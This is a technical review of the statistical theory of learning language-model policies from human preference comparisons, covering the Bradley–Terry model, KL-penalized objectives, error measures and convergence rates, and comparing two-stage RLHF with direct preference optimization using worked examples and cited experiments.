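# Sample complexity and convergence rates of policy learning from human preferences

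## Preference data and how a policy's error is measured

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses choices between alternatives instead of numerical scores. Its best-known use is in training language models. A model writes two answers to the same question, a person picks the better one, and a training procedure uses many thousands of these picks to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard statistical model of paired comparisons as early as 1952, and econometricians have long studied similar data as "discrete choice".

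Human judgments cost money, so it matters how many a learner needs. Theorists express this as either a convergence rate or a sample complexity. A convergence rate is how fast the learner's error shrinks as the number of comparisons n grows, for example n^(−1/2). Sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to bring the error below a chosen level ε. Both depend on how error is measured, and the three measures in use can give very different values for the same learner.

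Methods also differ in how they learn a policy from the same kind of comparison data. Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy against it, while direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Some newer methods drop the usual assumption about how choices depend on rewards.

### From choices to rewards

A comparison record consists of a prompt x, two responses y0 and y1, and a label z, which is 1 if the person preferred y1 and 0 if the person preferred y0. A policy π(y | x) gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy in this sense. In the simplest setting, both responses come from the model as it was before preference training, which is called the reference policy, π_ref.

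People often disagree about which response is better. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, list agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. Theorists therefore treat a label as a random draw. They posit a latent reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and a link function Φ that turns a difference in reward into a probability:

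P(z = 1) = Φ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y0) )

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, interprets this formula as a model of how people choose. Each person values a response at its reward plus a random personal shock and picks the response with the larger sum. Φ is then the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two shocks. If that difference follows a logistic distribution, Φ is the logistic curve σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win, and the better response wins 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1 and 95% when they differ by 3. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, the probit.

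Comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot reveal a constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, that two rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent shift imply the same choice probabilities and the same best policy. The scale of the reward is harder to handle. When the link function is fixed in advance as the logistic curve, a reward difference of 1 corresponds to a specific choice probability. But if the link function is unknown, the scale cannot be determined, because doubling every reward and making the curve half as steep leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

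The formula also uses the same reward for everyone. Korbak and colleagues point out that annotators' disagreements cast doubt on whether there is a ground truth, since some of the roughly 30% who dissent may want something else. Most bounds in this literature assume this shared reward.

### The penalized objective and its solution

A learner that knew the reward exactly would still need a rule for turning it into a policy. Maximizing expected reward alone gives a poor policy. Korbak and colleagues note that the maximizing policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and that a language model trained this way loses its variety and fluency.

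The usual remedy is a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses from π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The penalized objective, averaged over prompts, is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the temperature β sets the price of departure. The policy that maximizes it has a closed form:

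π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt x sum to 1. The best policy reweights each of the reference policy's probabilities by an exponential in the response's reward. It stays close to the reference policy when β is large and moves further away as β shrinks. Many theoretical papers use 1/η in place of β, so a large η means a weak penalty.

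Taking logarithms turns the formula round and expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting one response's reward from another's cancels it. This leaves β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios of policy to reference policy. Kallus calls that difference the index of the comparison. The index is the only quantity that links a policy to a label, and DPO is based on it.

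Kallus maximizes reward subject to a divergence of at most κ, instead of penalizing divergence in the objective. The solution has the same form, with β set so that the divergence equals κ. The constraint also removes the scale problem, because doubling the reward doubles the β that meets the constraint and leaves the policy unchanged.

### What a learner must estimate, and what it takes for granted

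A nuisance is an unknown quantity that a learner must estimate or assume only in order to learn the policy. The reward model is a nuisance in two-stage RLHF, and so is the link function if it isn't assumed to be logistic. Z(x) would be a nuisance that is very hard to compute, since it sums over every possible response, and much of DPO's appeal is that Z(x) cancels.

Most rates also assume realizability, meaning that the true reward, or the best policy, belongs to the class of functions the learner searches. Realizability of the reward and realizability of the policy are separate assumptions. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) mention an early project that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and when the classes differ so much in size, both assumptions need not hold or fail together. Shi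 and colleagues show that when both hold and data are unlimited, two-stage RLHF and DPO reach the same optimal value. Any difference between the two methods must then come from limited data or from a class that lacks the true reward or the best policy.

Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that the target policy would give. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, measure it by the largest value of π_opt/π_ref over all prompts and responses. A value of 100 means that the best policy gives some response 100 times as often as the policy that produced the data, so the data may contain few examples of it. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that the penalty keeps this ratio at or below e^(1/β). This limit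 is 2.7 at β = 1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so it guarantees little when β is small. Some results require the data to cover every policy the learner might consider, but *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that covering the best policy is enough for the fast rates derived below.

### Three meanings of "ranking"

The word "ranking" turns up all over this literature, in senses that are easy to confuse.

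In ranked data, a person puts several responses in order instead of choosing between two. The usual model is Plackett–Luce, which picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(reward), then fills each later place from the remaining responses by the same rule. With two responses, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The AUC (area under the curve) is a ranking objective for training a policy. It is the probability that the policy assigns a higher index to a randomly chosen comparison that the second response won than to one that the first response won. The two comparisons usually have different prompts. Kallus distinguishes the AUC from a simpler measure, how often the sign of the index matches the label within a single comparison. Any increasing link preserves the order of the indices, so a learner can maximize the AUC without knowing the link.

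A policy's own ordering of responses is a third thing: whether it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. One might expect a well-trained policy to do so nearly always. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show why it need not. If a fraction α of raters prefer the winner, perfect optimization gives

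π_opt(winner)/π_opt(loser) = π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser) · ( α/(1 − α) )^(1/β)

Suppose the reference policy makes the loser ten times as likely as the winner, 73% of raters prefer the winner, and β is 1. The last factor is then about 2.7, which raises the winner-to-loser probability ratio from 0.1 to 0.27, so the loser is still nearly four times as likely. The policy has no error under the penalized objective, even though it ranks the pair against most raters' preference.

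Chen and colleagues also found that several small models from 2023 and 2024 fell far short even of this standard. With perfect optimization, Gemma 7B IT would have ordered between 67% and 100% of the pairs in one dataset correctly, depending on β, but it ordered only 40% correctly. The reference policy therefore accounts for some wrong orderings, and imperfect training accounts for many more.

### Three measures of error

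The most direct measure of a policy's error is the distance between the learned policy π̂ and the best policy π_opt. Kallus uses the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences in probability, and proves that it is at most a constant times the error in the policy's log-ratios, after allowing for shifts and scale. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, use the distance between parameters and the KL divergence from the best policy to the learned one. They regard closeness to the target policy as a stricter test than high reward, because a policy can earn high reward after collapsing onto a few responses.

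A second measure is the value gap without the penalty, which is how far the learned policy's expected reward falls below the maximum. It comes from classical work on bandits and reinforcement learning, where the best policy takes the best action. Wu and colleagues cite the traditional lower bound for that setting, which is of order 1/ε² samples. The measure is poorly suited to a penalized learner, because a policy of the form π_opt spreads its probability over many responses by design and so stays a fixed distance below the reward-only optimum however much data it has.

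The third measure counts the penalty: J(π_opt) − J(π̂). Shi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Ji and colleagues all judge policies by the penalized value, and it has a property that the other two lack. To see it, substitute the expression for the reward in terms of π_opt into the objective. The reference policy drops out, leaving

J(π) = β · E[ log Z(x) ] − β · E[ KL(π ‖ π_opt) ]

with both averages over prompts. The first term does not involve π. The second is zero at π = π_opt. Subtracting the value of the learned policy from that of the best one gives

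J(π_opt) − J(π̂) = β · E[ KL(π̂ ‖ π_opt) ]

The penalized gap is exactly the temperature times the KL divergence from the learned policy to the best one. This equality involves no statistics and holds for any policy whose responses the reference policy could also produce, however that policy was learned. Rafailov and colleagues use the same rearrangement as a step in deriving the closed form, and Korbak and colleagues interpret it to mean that penalized training approximates a target distribution. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove the corresponding equality for two-player games.

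### Why a small reward error costs so little

Near π_opt, the KL divergence grows with the square of the discrepancy, so the penalized gap does too. If the learner plugs an estimated reward into the closed form, the logarithms of the learned and best policies differ, up to a shift, by the reward error divided by β. Zhang and colleagues use a standard inequality that bounds the KL divergence between two such policies by half the square of the largest difference. The penalized gap is therefore at most e²/(2β), where e is the largest reward error on any response.

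A learner with finite data usually controls the average error better than the largest error. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) bound the penalized gap by 1/β times the mean squared reward error, averaged over responses from a policy that is optimal for a blend of the true and estimated rewards. Fitting a reward model to n records typically leaves an error of order n^(−1/2) in the reward, so the mean squared error and the penalized gap are both of order 1/n. Earlier analyses of the same learner and objective bounded the gap by the absolute reward error, which gave a rate of n^(−1/2) and therefore required about 1/ε² samples instead of 1/ε to reach a gap of ε.

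For example, suppose a single prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives each probability 1/2, the true reward difference is 1, and β = 1. The best policy then chooses the better response with probability σ(1) = 0.731. A learner that estimates the reward difference as 0.8 chooses it with probability σ(0.8) = 0.690.

| Estimated reward difference | Probability of the better response | L1 distance from the best policy | Reward given up relative to the best policy | Penalized gap |
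|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.171 | 0.085 | 0.018 |
| 1.2 | 0.769 | 0.075 | −0.037 | 0.004 |

Going from 0.8 to 0.6 doubles the error in the estimate. It also roughly doubles the L1 distance and the lost reward, but the penalized gap grows about fourfold. This is because the gap is the lost reward minus the reduction in penalty. At an estimate of 0.8, the policy earns 0.041 less reward than π_opt, but its penalty is 0.037 lower because it stays closer to the reference policy. The last row shows that reward alone can be a misleading measure of error. An overconfident learner earns more reward than π_opt but still has a positive gap, because its penalty increases by more than its reward.

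The 1/n rate applies only once the target error ε is small compared with the temperature β. Zhao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, learning from Bradley–Terry comparisons takes a number of samples at least of the order of min(1/(βε), 1/ε²), times a factor for the size of the reward class. The first term is the smaller one only when ε is below β. Ji and colleagues found the same switch for a learner that sees numerical rewards. Their upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors and give a gap of order 1/n under a strong penalty and n^(−1/2) under a weak one, where the threshold between strong and weak depends on n. At low temperature, the best policy puts nearly all its probability on one response, and a modest reward error can shift that probability to the other.

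Penalized gaps are also comparable only at the same temperature, so comparing them across papers that use different temperatures is misleading. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) points out that the strength of the penalty changes the objective as well as the rate, and that under a strong enough penalty the reference policy may already be accurate enough without any data. In the two-response example, the untrained reference policy has a penalized gap of only 0.012 at β = 10. This is smaller than the gap of 0.018 at β = 1 for the learner that estimated 0.6, but it does not make the reference policy better.

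### From a rate to a number of comparisons

A convergence rate determines how the required sample size grows as the target error shrinks. If the error after n samples is at most c · n^(−a) for some constant c, it is at most ε once n reaches (c/ε)^(1/a). Halving this bound therefore takes twice as much data at a rate of 1/n, four times as much at n^(−1/2) and sixteen times as much at n^(−1/4).

The constant can matter as much as the exponent. Zhao and colleagues' upper bound on the number of comparisons needed includes a factor of e^B, where B is the largest possible reward. The logistic curve flattens at its ends, so when one response is far better than the other, nearly every label favors it and the labels give little information about the size of the difference.

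In the two-response example, n comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model determine the reward difference with a standard error of about 2.3/√n. At β = 1, this makes the average penalized gap about 1/(2n), so 500 comparisons reduce it to 0.001. The policy's expected reward differs from that of π_opt by about 0.44/√n, and getting this difference down to 0.001 takes nearly 200,000 comparisons, even though the data, learner and tolerance are the same. Kim and colleagues' lower bounds for learning from a fixed dataset include both exponents in one theorem, with n^(−1/2) for the parameters and 1/n for the KL divergence. Sample complexities of 1/ε and 1/ε² may therefore describe equally good policies, so one has to check the measure of error before concluding that either method learns faster.

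## The case for learning a reward first

Two-stage RLHF uses all the human labels in the first stage, to fit the reward model. The reward is a nuisance parameter, but proponents of this approach consider it easy to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, treats fitting the reward as ordinary supervised learning. Once the reward model is fitted, the learner can score any number of new responses without more human labels. It can also use algorithms designed for numerical rewards, a step that *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) turns into a general reduction.

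### Fitting the reward by maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how many comparisons the first stage takes when the reward is linear:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d known numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and the response, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. In a language model, φ is usually the network without its last layer. Zhu and colleagues hold φ fixed and learn only θ, although developers often train the features too.

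Write u_i for the difference in features between responses y1 and y0 in record i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, y1 wins with probability σ(θ · u_i). The maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ minimizes the logistic loss

L(θ) = −(1/n) · Σ log σ( ±θ · u_i )

with a plus sign if y1 won and a minus sign if y0 won. A record adds little to the loss when the model gave the actual winner a high probability. Since a constant added to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, the best fit is unique only after some convention. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) fixes the reward of one reference response, while Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero.

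The distance between θ̂ and the true weights depends on the noise in the loss and on its curvature. At the true weights, each record's contribution to the slope of the loss is its feature difference u_i times the gap between the label and its expected value. These gaps average zero, so the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a slope of order √(d/n), measured relative to the spread of the features.

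A sharply curved loss holds the estimate in place against this noise, while a flat one lets it drift. Let Δ be the error in the weights, and let S be the root mean square of Δ · u_i over the n records. The curvature in the direction of Δ is at least γS², where γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences. Because θ̂ has a loss no higher than the true weights do, the rise due to curvature cannot exceed the fall due to noise:

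γ · S² ≤ c · √(d/n) · S

Let S be the typical error in the estimated reward difference across the pairs in the data. Dividing by S shows that this error is at most (c/γ) · √(d/n), where c depends only on the chosen confidence level. Because S is measured on those pairs, the bound applies to the directions the data cover. Doubling the number of features d doubles the number of comparisons n needed for the same accuracy. Extreme rewards make the bound much worse, because the slope of the logistic curve is 0.25 where two responses are equally good, 0.045 at a reward difference of 3 and 0.0025 at a difference of 6.

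Zhu and colleagues analyze a greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, and measure its lost reward without a KL penalty. Their rate is therefore √(d/n). With a KL penalty and adequate coverage, the gap in the penalized objective scales with the square of the reward error, so the rate is d/n for a fixed temperature.

The √(d/n) rate is also a worst-case figure. Chen and Tan studied the same setting of linear rewards and a fixed dataset, and their algorithm's loss falls exponentially in n, at a rate that depends on the gap in reward between the best response and the others. A greedy policy makes no error once the estimate ranks the best response first, but a penalized policy has no such cutoff because even small changes in the estimated reward shift its probabilities.

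### A good fit can give a bad policy

The error S counts only directions in which the compared responses differ, and it gives rare directions very little weight. Zhu and colleagues show how this can go wrong in an example with one prompt, four responses and three features. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). One of the n comparisons is between B and C, and the other n − 1 are between A and B.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate if B beats C | Lowest plausible reward |
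|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | just under 0.1 |

The last two columns are for large n. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of its weight, about 0.1. B and C differ only in the first feature, and the estimate of its weight depends on a single label. C is better than B by one unit, but B wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the likelihood is highest at the largest first weight that the assumed bound on the weights allows. The greedy learner then picks A and loses 1.0 relative to D.

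Further comparisons of A with B do not help, so the expected loss levels off at about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove that it never falls below 0.1. The fit still appears to improve, because the one large error has a weight of only 1/n in S². In their simulations, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, the fit also improves while the policy stays bad.

Their fix is pessimism. The learner considers all the weights within the error bound of θ̂, finds each policy's lowest value under those weights, and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. It measures values relative to a baseline response, here C. One label is compatible with a first weight anywhere between about −1.46 and 1.36, so A and B rank last. Nobody compared D with anything, but it keeps nearly all its estimated reward because it differs from C in the same feature in which A differs from B, and the data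 cover that feature thoroughly. The learner therefore picks D.

The general argument is short. Suppose the true weights are among the plausible ones. The chosen policy is then worth at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy, because the learner took the maximum. So the loss is at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best policy:

suboptimality gap ≤ (c/γ) · √(d/n) · Λ

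Λ is large when the data poorly cover the features of the best policy's responses, and it is close to 1 in the example. It does not depend on how well the data cover bad policies. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee a gap below the order of Λ · √(d/n) on all problems with a given Λ, so pessimism has the best possible rate.

However, a pessimistic learner still can't learn what the comparisons don't cover. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which the best response is worth 1 because of a feature that no comparison involves. The pessimistic learner assumes the worst about that feature and picks a response worth at most 0, however many comparisons it has.

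The set of plausible weights is also hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy has a similar effect, but in the four-response example it helps only partly. If the reference policy gives all four responses equal probability and β = 1, the penalized policy fitted to the bad estimate still gives A and B a combined probability of 80%, compared with 27% under the best policy. The fitted policy's penalized gap is 0.60. This happens because the comparisons did not come from the reference policy. If they had, four of the six possible pairs would have carried information about the first weight.

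### Ranked lists of responses

For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked people to rank K responses at a time. It split each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fitted the reward as if each pair were a separate comparison. The pairs are not independent, since a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. The alternative is to maximize the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the full ranking.

Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge at the √(d/n) rate, where n is now the number of lists, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance when n is large. Their bound for limited data is worse for the full likelihood by a factor of K², but they attribute this to a loose proof. In simulations with lists of four and nine responses, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and the difference was greater for the longer lists.

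The lead is modest when the responses are close in quality. If all K rewards are equal, one can calculate both variances exactly, and their ratio is

4(K + 1)(K − H) / (3K(K − 1)), with H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K

Splitting then requires about 6% more lists at K = 4 and 14% more at K = 9, and the figure approaches 33% for very long lists. By the same calculation, a ranking of four responses is worth about 3.8 independent comparisons instead of the six that splitting produces, and a ranking of nine is worth about 12 instead of 36. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* takes a more cautious approach and uses only pairs that share no response, which gives two independent comparisons from a list of four and four from a list of nine. People can't reliably rank long lists (Zhu and colleagues cite advice to stop at seven), so rankings improve the constant in the rate but not the exponent.

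Such a small advantage is easy to lose in practice. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings improve sample efficiency under Plackett–Luce but found that splitting the same rankings into pairs was faster and gave better results. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) points out that splitting can give inconsistent estimates in general, but works under Plackett–Luce because the odds between two responses do not depend on what else is in the list.

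### Rewards that are not linear

Modern reward models are neural networks, so the linear analysis covers at best their last layer. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a guarantee for an arbitrary class of reward functions. Their main subject is whether a learner needs feedback on each step of a solution or only on the outcome, and they treat preferences between whole sequences of steps as a kind of outcome feedback. The learner picks the reward in the class with the highest likelihood. For sequences of H steps with total reward between 0 and V, the error in the estimated reward differences is at most of the order of

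H^(3/2) · V · e^(2V) · √( C · log(size of the class) / n )

The logarithm replaces the dimension d, so squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of comparisons needed. The exponential has a larger effect. It is about 400 at V = 3, and the number of comparisons grows with its square. Jia and colleagues regard this factor as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model.

C measures coverage one step at a time. This is the main advance over earlier bounds, which compared the probabilities of entire sequences. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the data come from random choices, and the target policy always takes the same action. The target policy's sequence is about a million times as likely under that policy as in the data, but C is only 2 if the situation at each step does not depend on earlier actions. For a language model that produces one token at a time,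 the situation at each step includes all the text so far, so the advantage over earlier bounds disappears. The learner in this theorem is not pessimistic either, so the data must cover the policy it ends up with as well as the best one.

Other work bounds the error in the network's parameters instead. When Zhu and colleagues extended their proof to nonlinear rewards, it left an error term that does not shrink as n grows, and they listed removing it as an open problem. The term comes from how the reward curves as the parameters change. Chen and colleagues noticed that this curvature is multiplied by label noise, which averages out over many records. Given enough data and some limits on the size and smoothness of the reward function, their bound goes to zero. They also claim an improvement for linear rewards, but it depends on fixing a regularization constant that Zhu and colleagues allow to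 shrink as n grows.

Chen and colleagues also made the bound computable. Earlier bounds depended on the unknown true parameters, whereas theirs uses the gradient of each estimated reward difference at the learned parameters. The learner builds a matrix from these gradients, and the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, α, measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction. The learner can then choose new comparisons that raise α. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, a model trained on 100 comparisons labeled using the task's own reward predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 samples chosen at random raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen with the help of α instead raised it to 96%.

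That reward model had only 84 parameters. The bound gives no guarantee when α is zero, and α must be zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters, because n gradients cannot span more than n directions. In a reward model with billions of parameters, the parameters far outnumber the comparisons, so the bound is uninformative unless the learner trains only a small part of the model.

The results above assume that the learner finds the best policy for its estimated reward. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that if the rewards vary too little, the objective is nearly flat, and optimization can be extremely slow even when the reward model is perfectly accurate.

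### When the class lacks the true reward

The standing objection to learning a reward first is that all these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the model class contains the true reward. With unlimited data, the logistic loss equals the randomness in the labels, which no model can remove, plus the average KL divergence from the true win probabilities to the modeled ones. This divergence can reach zero under realizability. Otherwise, maximum likelihood converges to the member of the class with the smallest divergence, and more data cannot remove the error that remains.

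When the reward class cannot represent the true reward, the choice of comparison pairs affects what the learner converges to as well as how fast it gets there. This happens, for example, if the reward model is linear in answer length but raters like medium answers best, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for short, medium and long answers. If half the comparisons are between short and medium answers and half between medium and long, the two halves cancel and the fitted slope is zero. The learned policy then equals the reference policy. If that policy gives the three lengths equal probability and β = 1, the penalized gap stays at 0.12 however many comparisons are collected. If 90% of the comparisons are instead between short and medium answers, the fitted slope is 0.78 and the model rates long answers highest, although raters like them no better than short ones.

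Chen and colleagues leave open whether any useful bound holds when the true reward is outside the reward class. A larger class is more likely to contain the true reward, but it raises d or the logarithm of the class's size, and therefore the number of comparisons required. Two-stage RLHF therefore works best when a small class contains the true reward. DPO instead requires its policy class to contain the best policy, and which requirement is easier to meet depends on the problem.

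## The case for fitting the policy directly

Although the goal is a policy, two-stage RLHF uses its human labels to fit a reward model, whereas DPO uses them to fit the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rewriting the reward model's likelihood in terms of the policy, which turns policy learning into the same kind of classification problem as reward fitting.

### From a reward likelihood to a policy likelihood

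The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of a label depends only on the difference between the two rewards. That difference is β times the best policy's index for the comparison, because Z(x) cancels. If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, substituting the index for the rewards gives

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β · [ log( π_opt(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π_opt(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

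The bracket is the index, with the winner's log-ratio first, and the reward has dropped out. DPO replaces the unknown π_opt with a candidate policy π and looks for the candidate that makes the labels most likely. In other words, it minimizes

L(π) = −(1/n) · Σ log σ( β · index_i(π) )

This is the logistic loss of a reward model, with β times the index in place of the reward difference. The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward.

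Suppose the reference policy gives the winner probability 0.10 and the loser 0.20, while the candidate gives them 0.15 and 0.10. The winner's log-ratio is log 1.5 = 0.405 and the loser's is log 0.5 = −0.693, so the index is 1.099. At β = 1, the candidate's implied probability that the winner wins is σ(1.099) = 0.75, and the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.288. Before training, the candidate equals the reference policy, so the index is 0 and the loss is 0.693.

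Each comparison raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight of β times the probability the candidate gave to the wrong outcome. Here that weight is 0.25. If a second rater picks the other response, the push reverses, with a weight of 0.75. Three votes for the first response therefore balance one against it, and training stops at this index when 75% of raters prefer the first response. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weights can make the language model degenerate.

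The temperature β strongly affects how far the policy must move. At β = 0.1, the same candidate implies a win probability of only 0.53. To reach 0.75, it would have to raise the winner-to-loser ratio by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000, instead of 3.

The loss also depends only on the index, so it doesn't determine the two probabilities themselves. A candidate that gives the winner 0.05 and the loser 0.033 has the same loss of 0.288, although it halves the probability of the preferred response. Only comparisons with other responses can rule out such a candidate.

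### What drops out and what remains

DPO doesn't estimate a separate reward model or compute Z(x). It also uses no reinforcement learning, so the model doesn't have to generate responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO loses no generality if the policy can be any distribution. Adding a prompt-dependent constant to a reward changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy, and exactly one such shift makes Z(x) = 1. The shifted reward then has the form β · log(π/π_ref), so DPO can represent it.

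Fitting the policy directly still assumes a logistic link, and a wrong link distorts the fitted index just as it distorts a fitted reward. The learner must know the reference policy's probabilities, since they enter every term of the loss. Ideally, the compared responses also come from that policy. When Rafailov and colleagues did not have the model behind a public dataset, they trained a substitute on the preferred responses. The loss also includes the temperature β, so changing β requires a new training run, whereas a reward model can be used with any β. The policy class must also contain the best policy.

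For log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features apart from the normalizing term, DPO is logistic regression with a known offset for the reference policy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to prove finite-sample bounds that depend on the number of policy features instead of reward features.

The first experiments favored DPO. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with two-stage training by PPO (proximal policy optimization), then the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for the second stage. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human raters chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The models also completed movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO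 at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. A learner with the true reward has no estimation error, so PPO's lower reward in that case must have come from poor optimization. The result is good evidence that DPO is easier to run, but little evidence about which method needs fewer comparisons.

### A reward model cannot add information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic argument for direct fitting, although it goes on to explain why two-stage training does better. The argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that no computation on data can increase the information they carry about their source. A reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it can lose information about the raters' preferences but can't add any. Generating new responses in the second stage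 doesn't add any either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person.

They also prove that under certain conditions it loses nothing. Suppose the reward class and the policy class correspond one to one, so that every reward in the class is the log-probability of some policy in the other, and every policy supplies such a reward. In the simplest version of the theorem, β is 1 and a bonus for randomness replaces the penalty for leaving the reference policy. The proof has two steps:

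1. Fitting the reward and fitting the policy minimize the same loss over the same set of functions. The best reward is therefore the log-probability of the best-fitting policy.
2. The second stage looks for the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the distribution proportional to exp(reward). That distribution is the best-fitting policy itself, which is in the class, so the second stage returns it.

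With a reference policy, the theorem also assumes that the best fits among all possible policies lie in the policy class. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods with unlimited data, but the theorem holds for any dataset, regardless of size. In the earlier example with two responses and a uniform reference policy, suppose 69% of the labels favor the better response. A reward model then estimates a reward difference of 0.8, and at β = 1 the second stage gives the better response probability 0.69. DPO reaches the same probability directly by setting the index to 0.8. Where the theorem applies, the two methods have the same error at every n and therefore the same convergence rate.

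However, the data-processing inequality limits only what a method could learn from the labels. Two methods can use the same comparisons differently, and often do when the theorem's conditions do not hold.

### Why two-stage training still wins in practice

Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same network. To make the reward model, they replace the layer that produces next-token probabilities with one that produces a single score. The two model classes should then be nearly equivalent. Swamy and colleagues tested whether the two methods give equally good policies in this setting. They trained Pythia language models on about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using the same starting model and data for the policy and the reward model.

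*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also used the DPO loss for both methods, to rule out differences between training algorithms. The two-stage learner generated 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied the DPO loss to the best and worst. This is a form of online DPO, which trains on responses newly generated by the policy itself. GPT-4o then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones on 600 posts. The win rates below are averaged over three training runs and come from the paper's conference version.

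| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the starting model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the DPO policy | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The two-stage learner leads by about 6 points after the same number of training steps. A sample of 600 posts gives each run a standard error of about 2 points, so this lead is unlikely to be noise, but the difference between the last two figures for the larger model could be noise. In another experiment, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons and found a roughly constant lead of 10 to 12 points, so more data did not help DPO catch up at the dataset sizes they tested.

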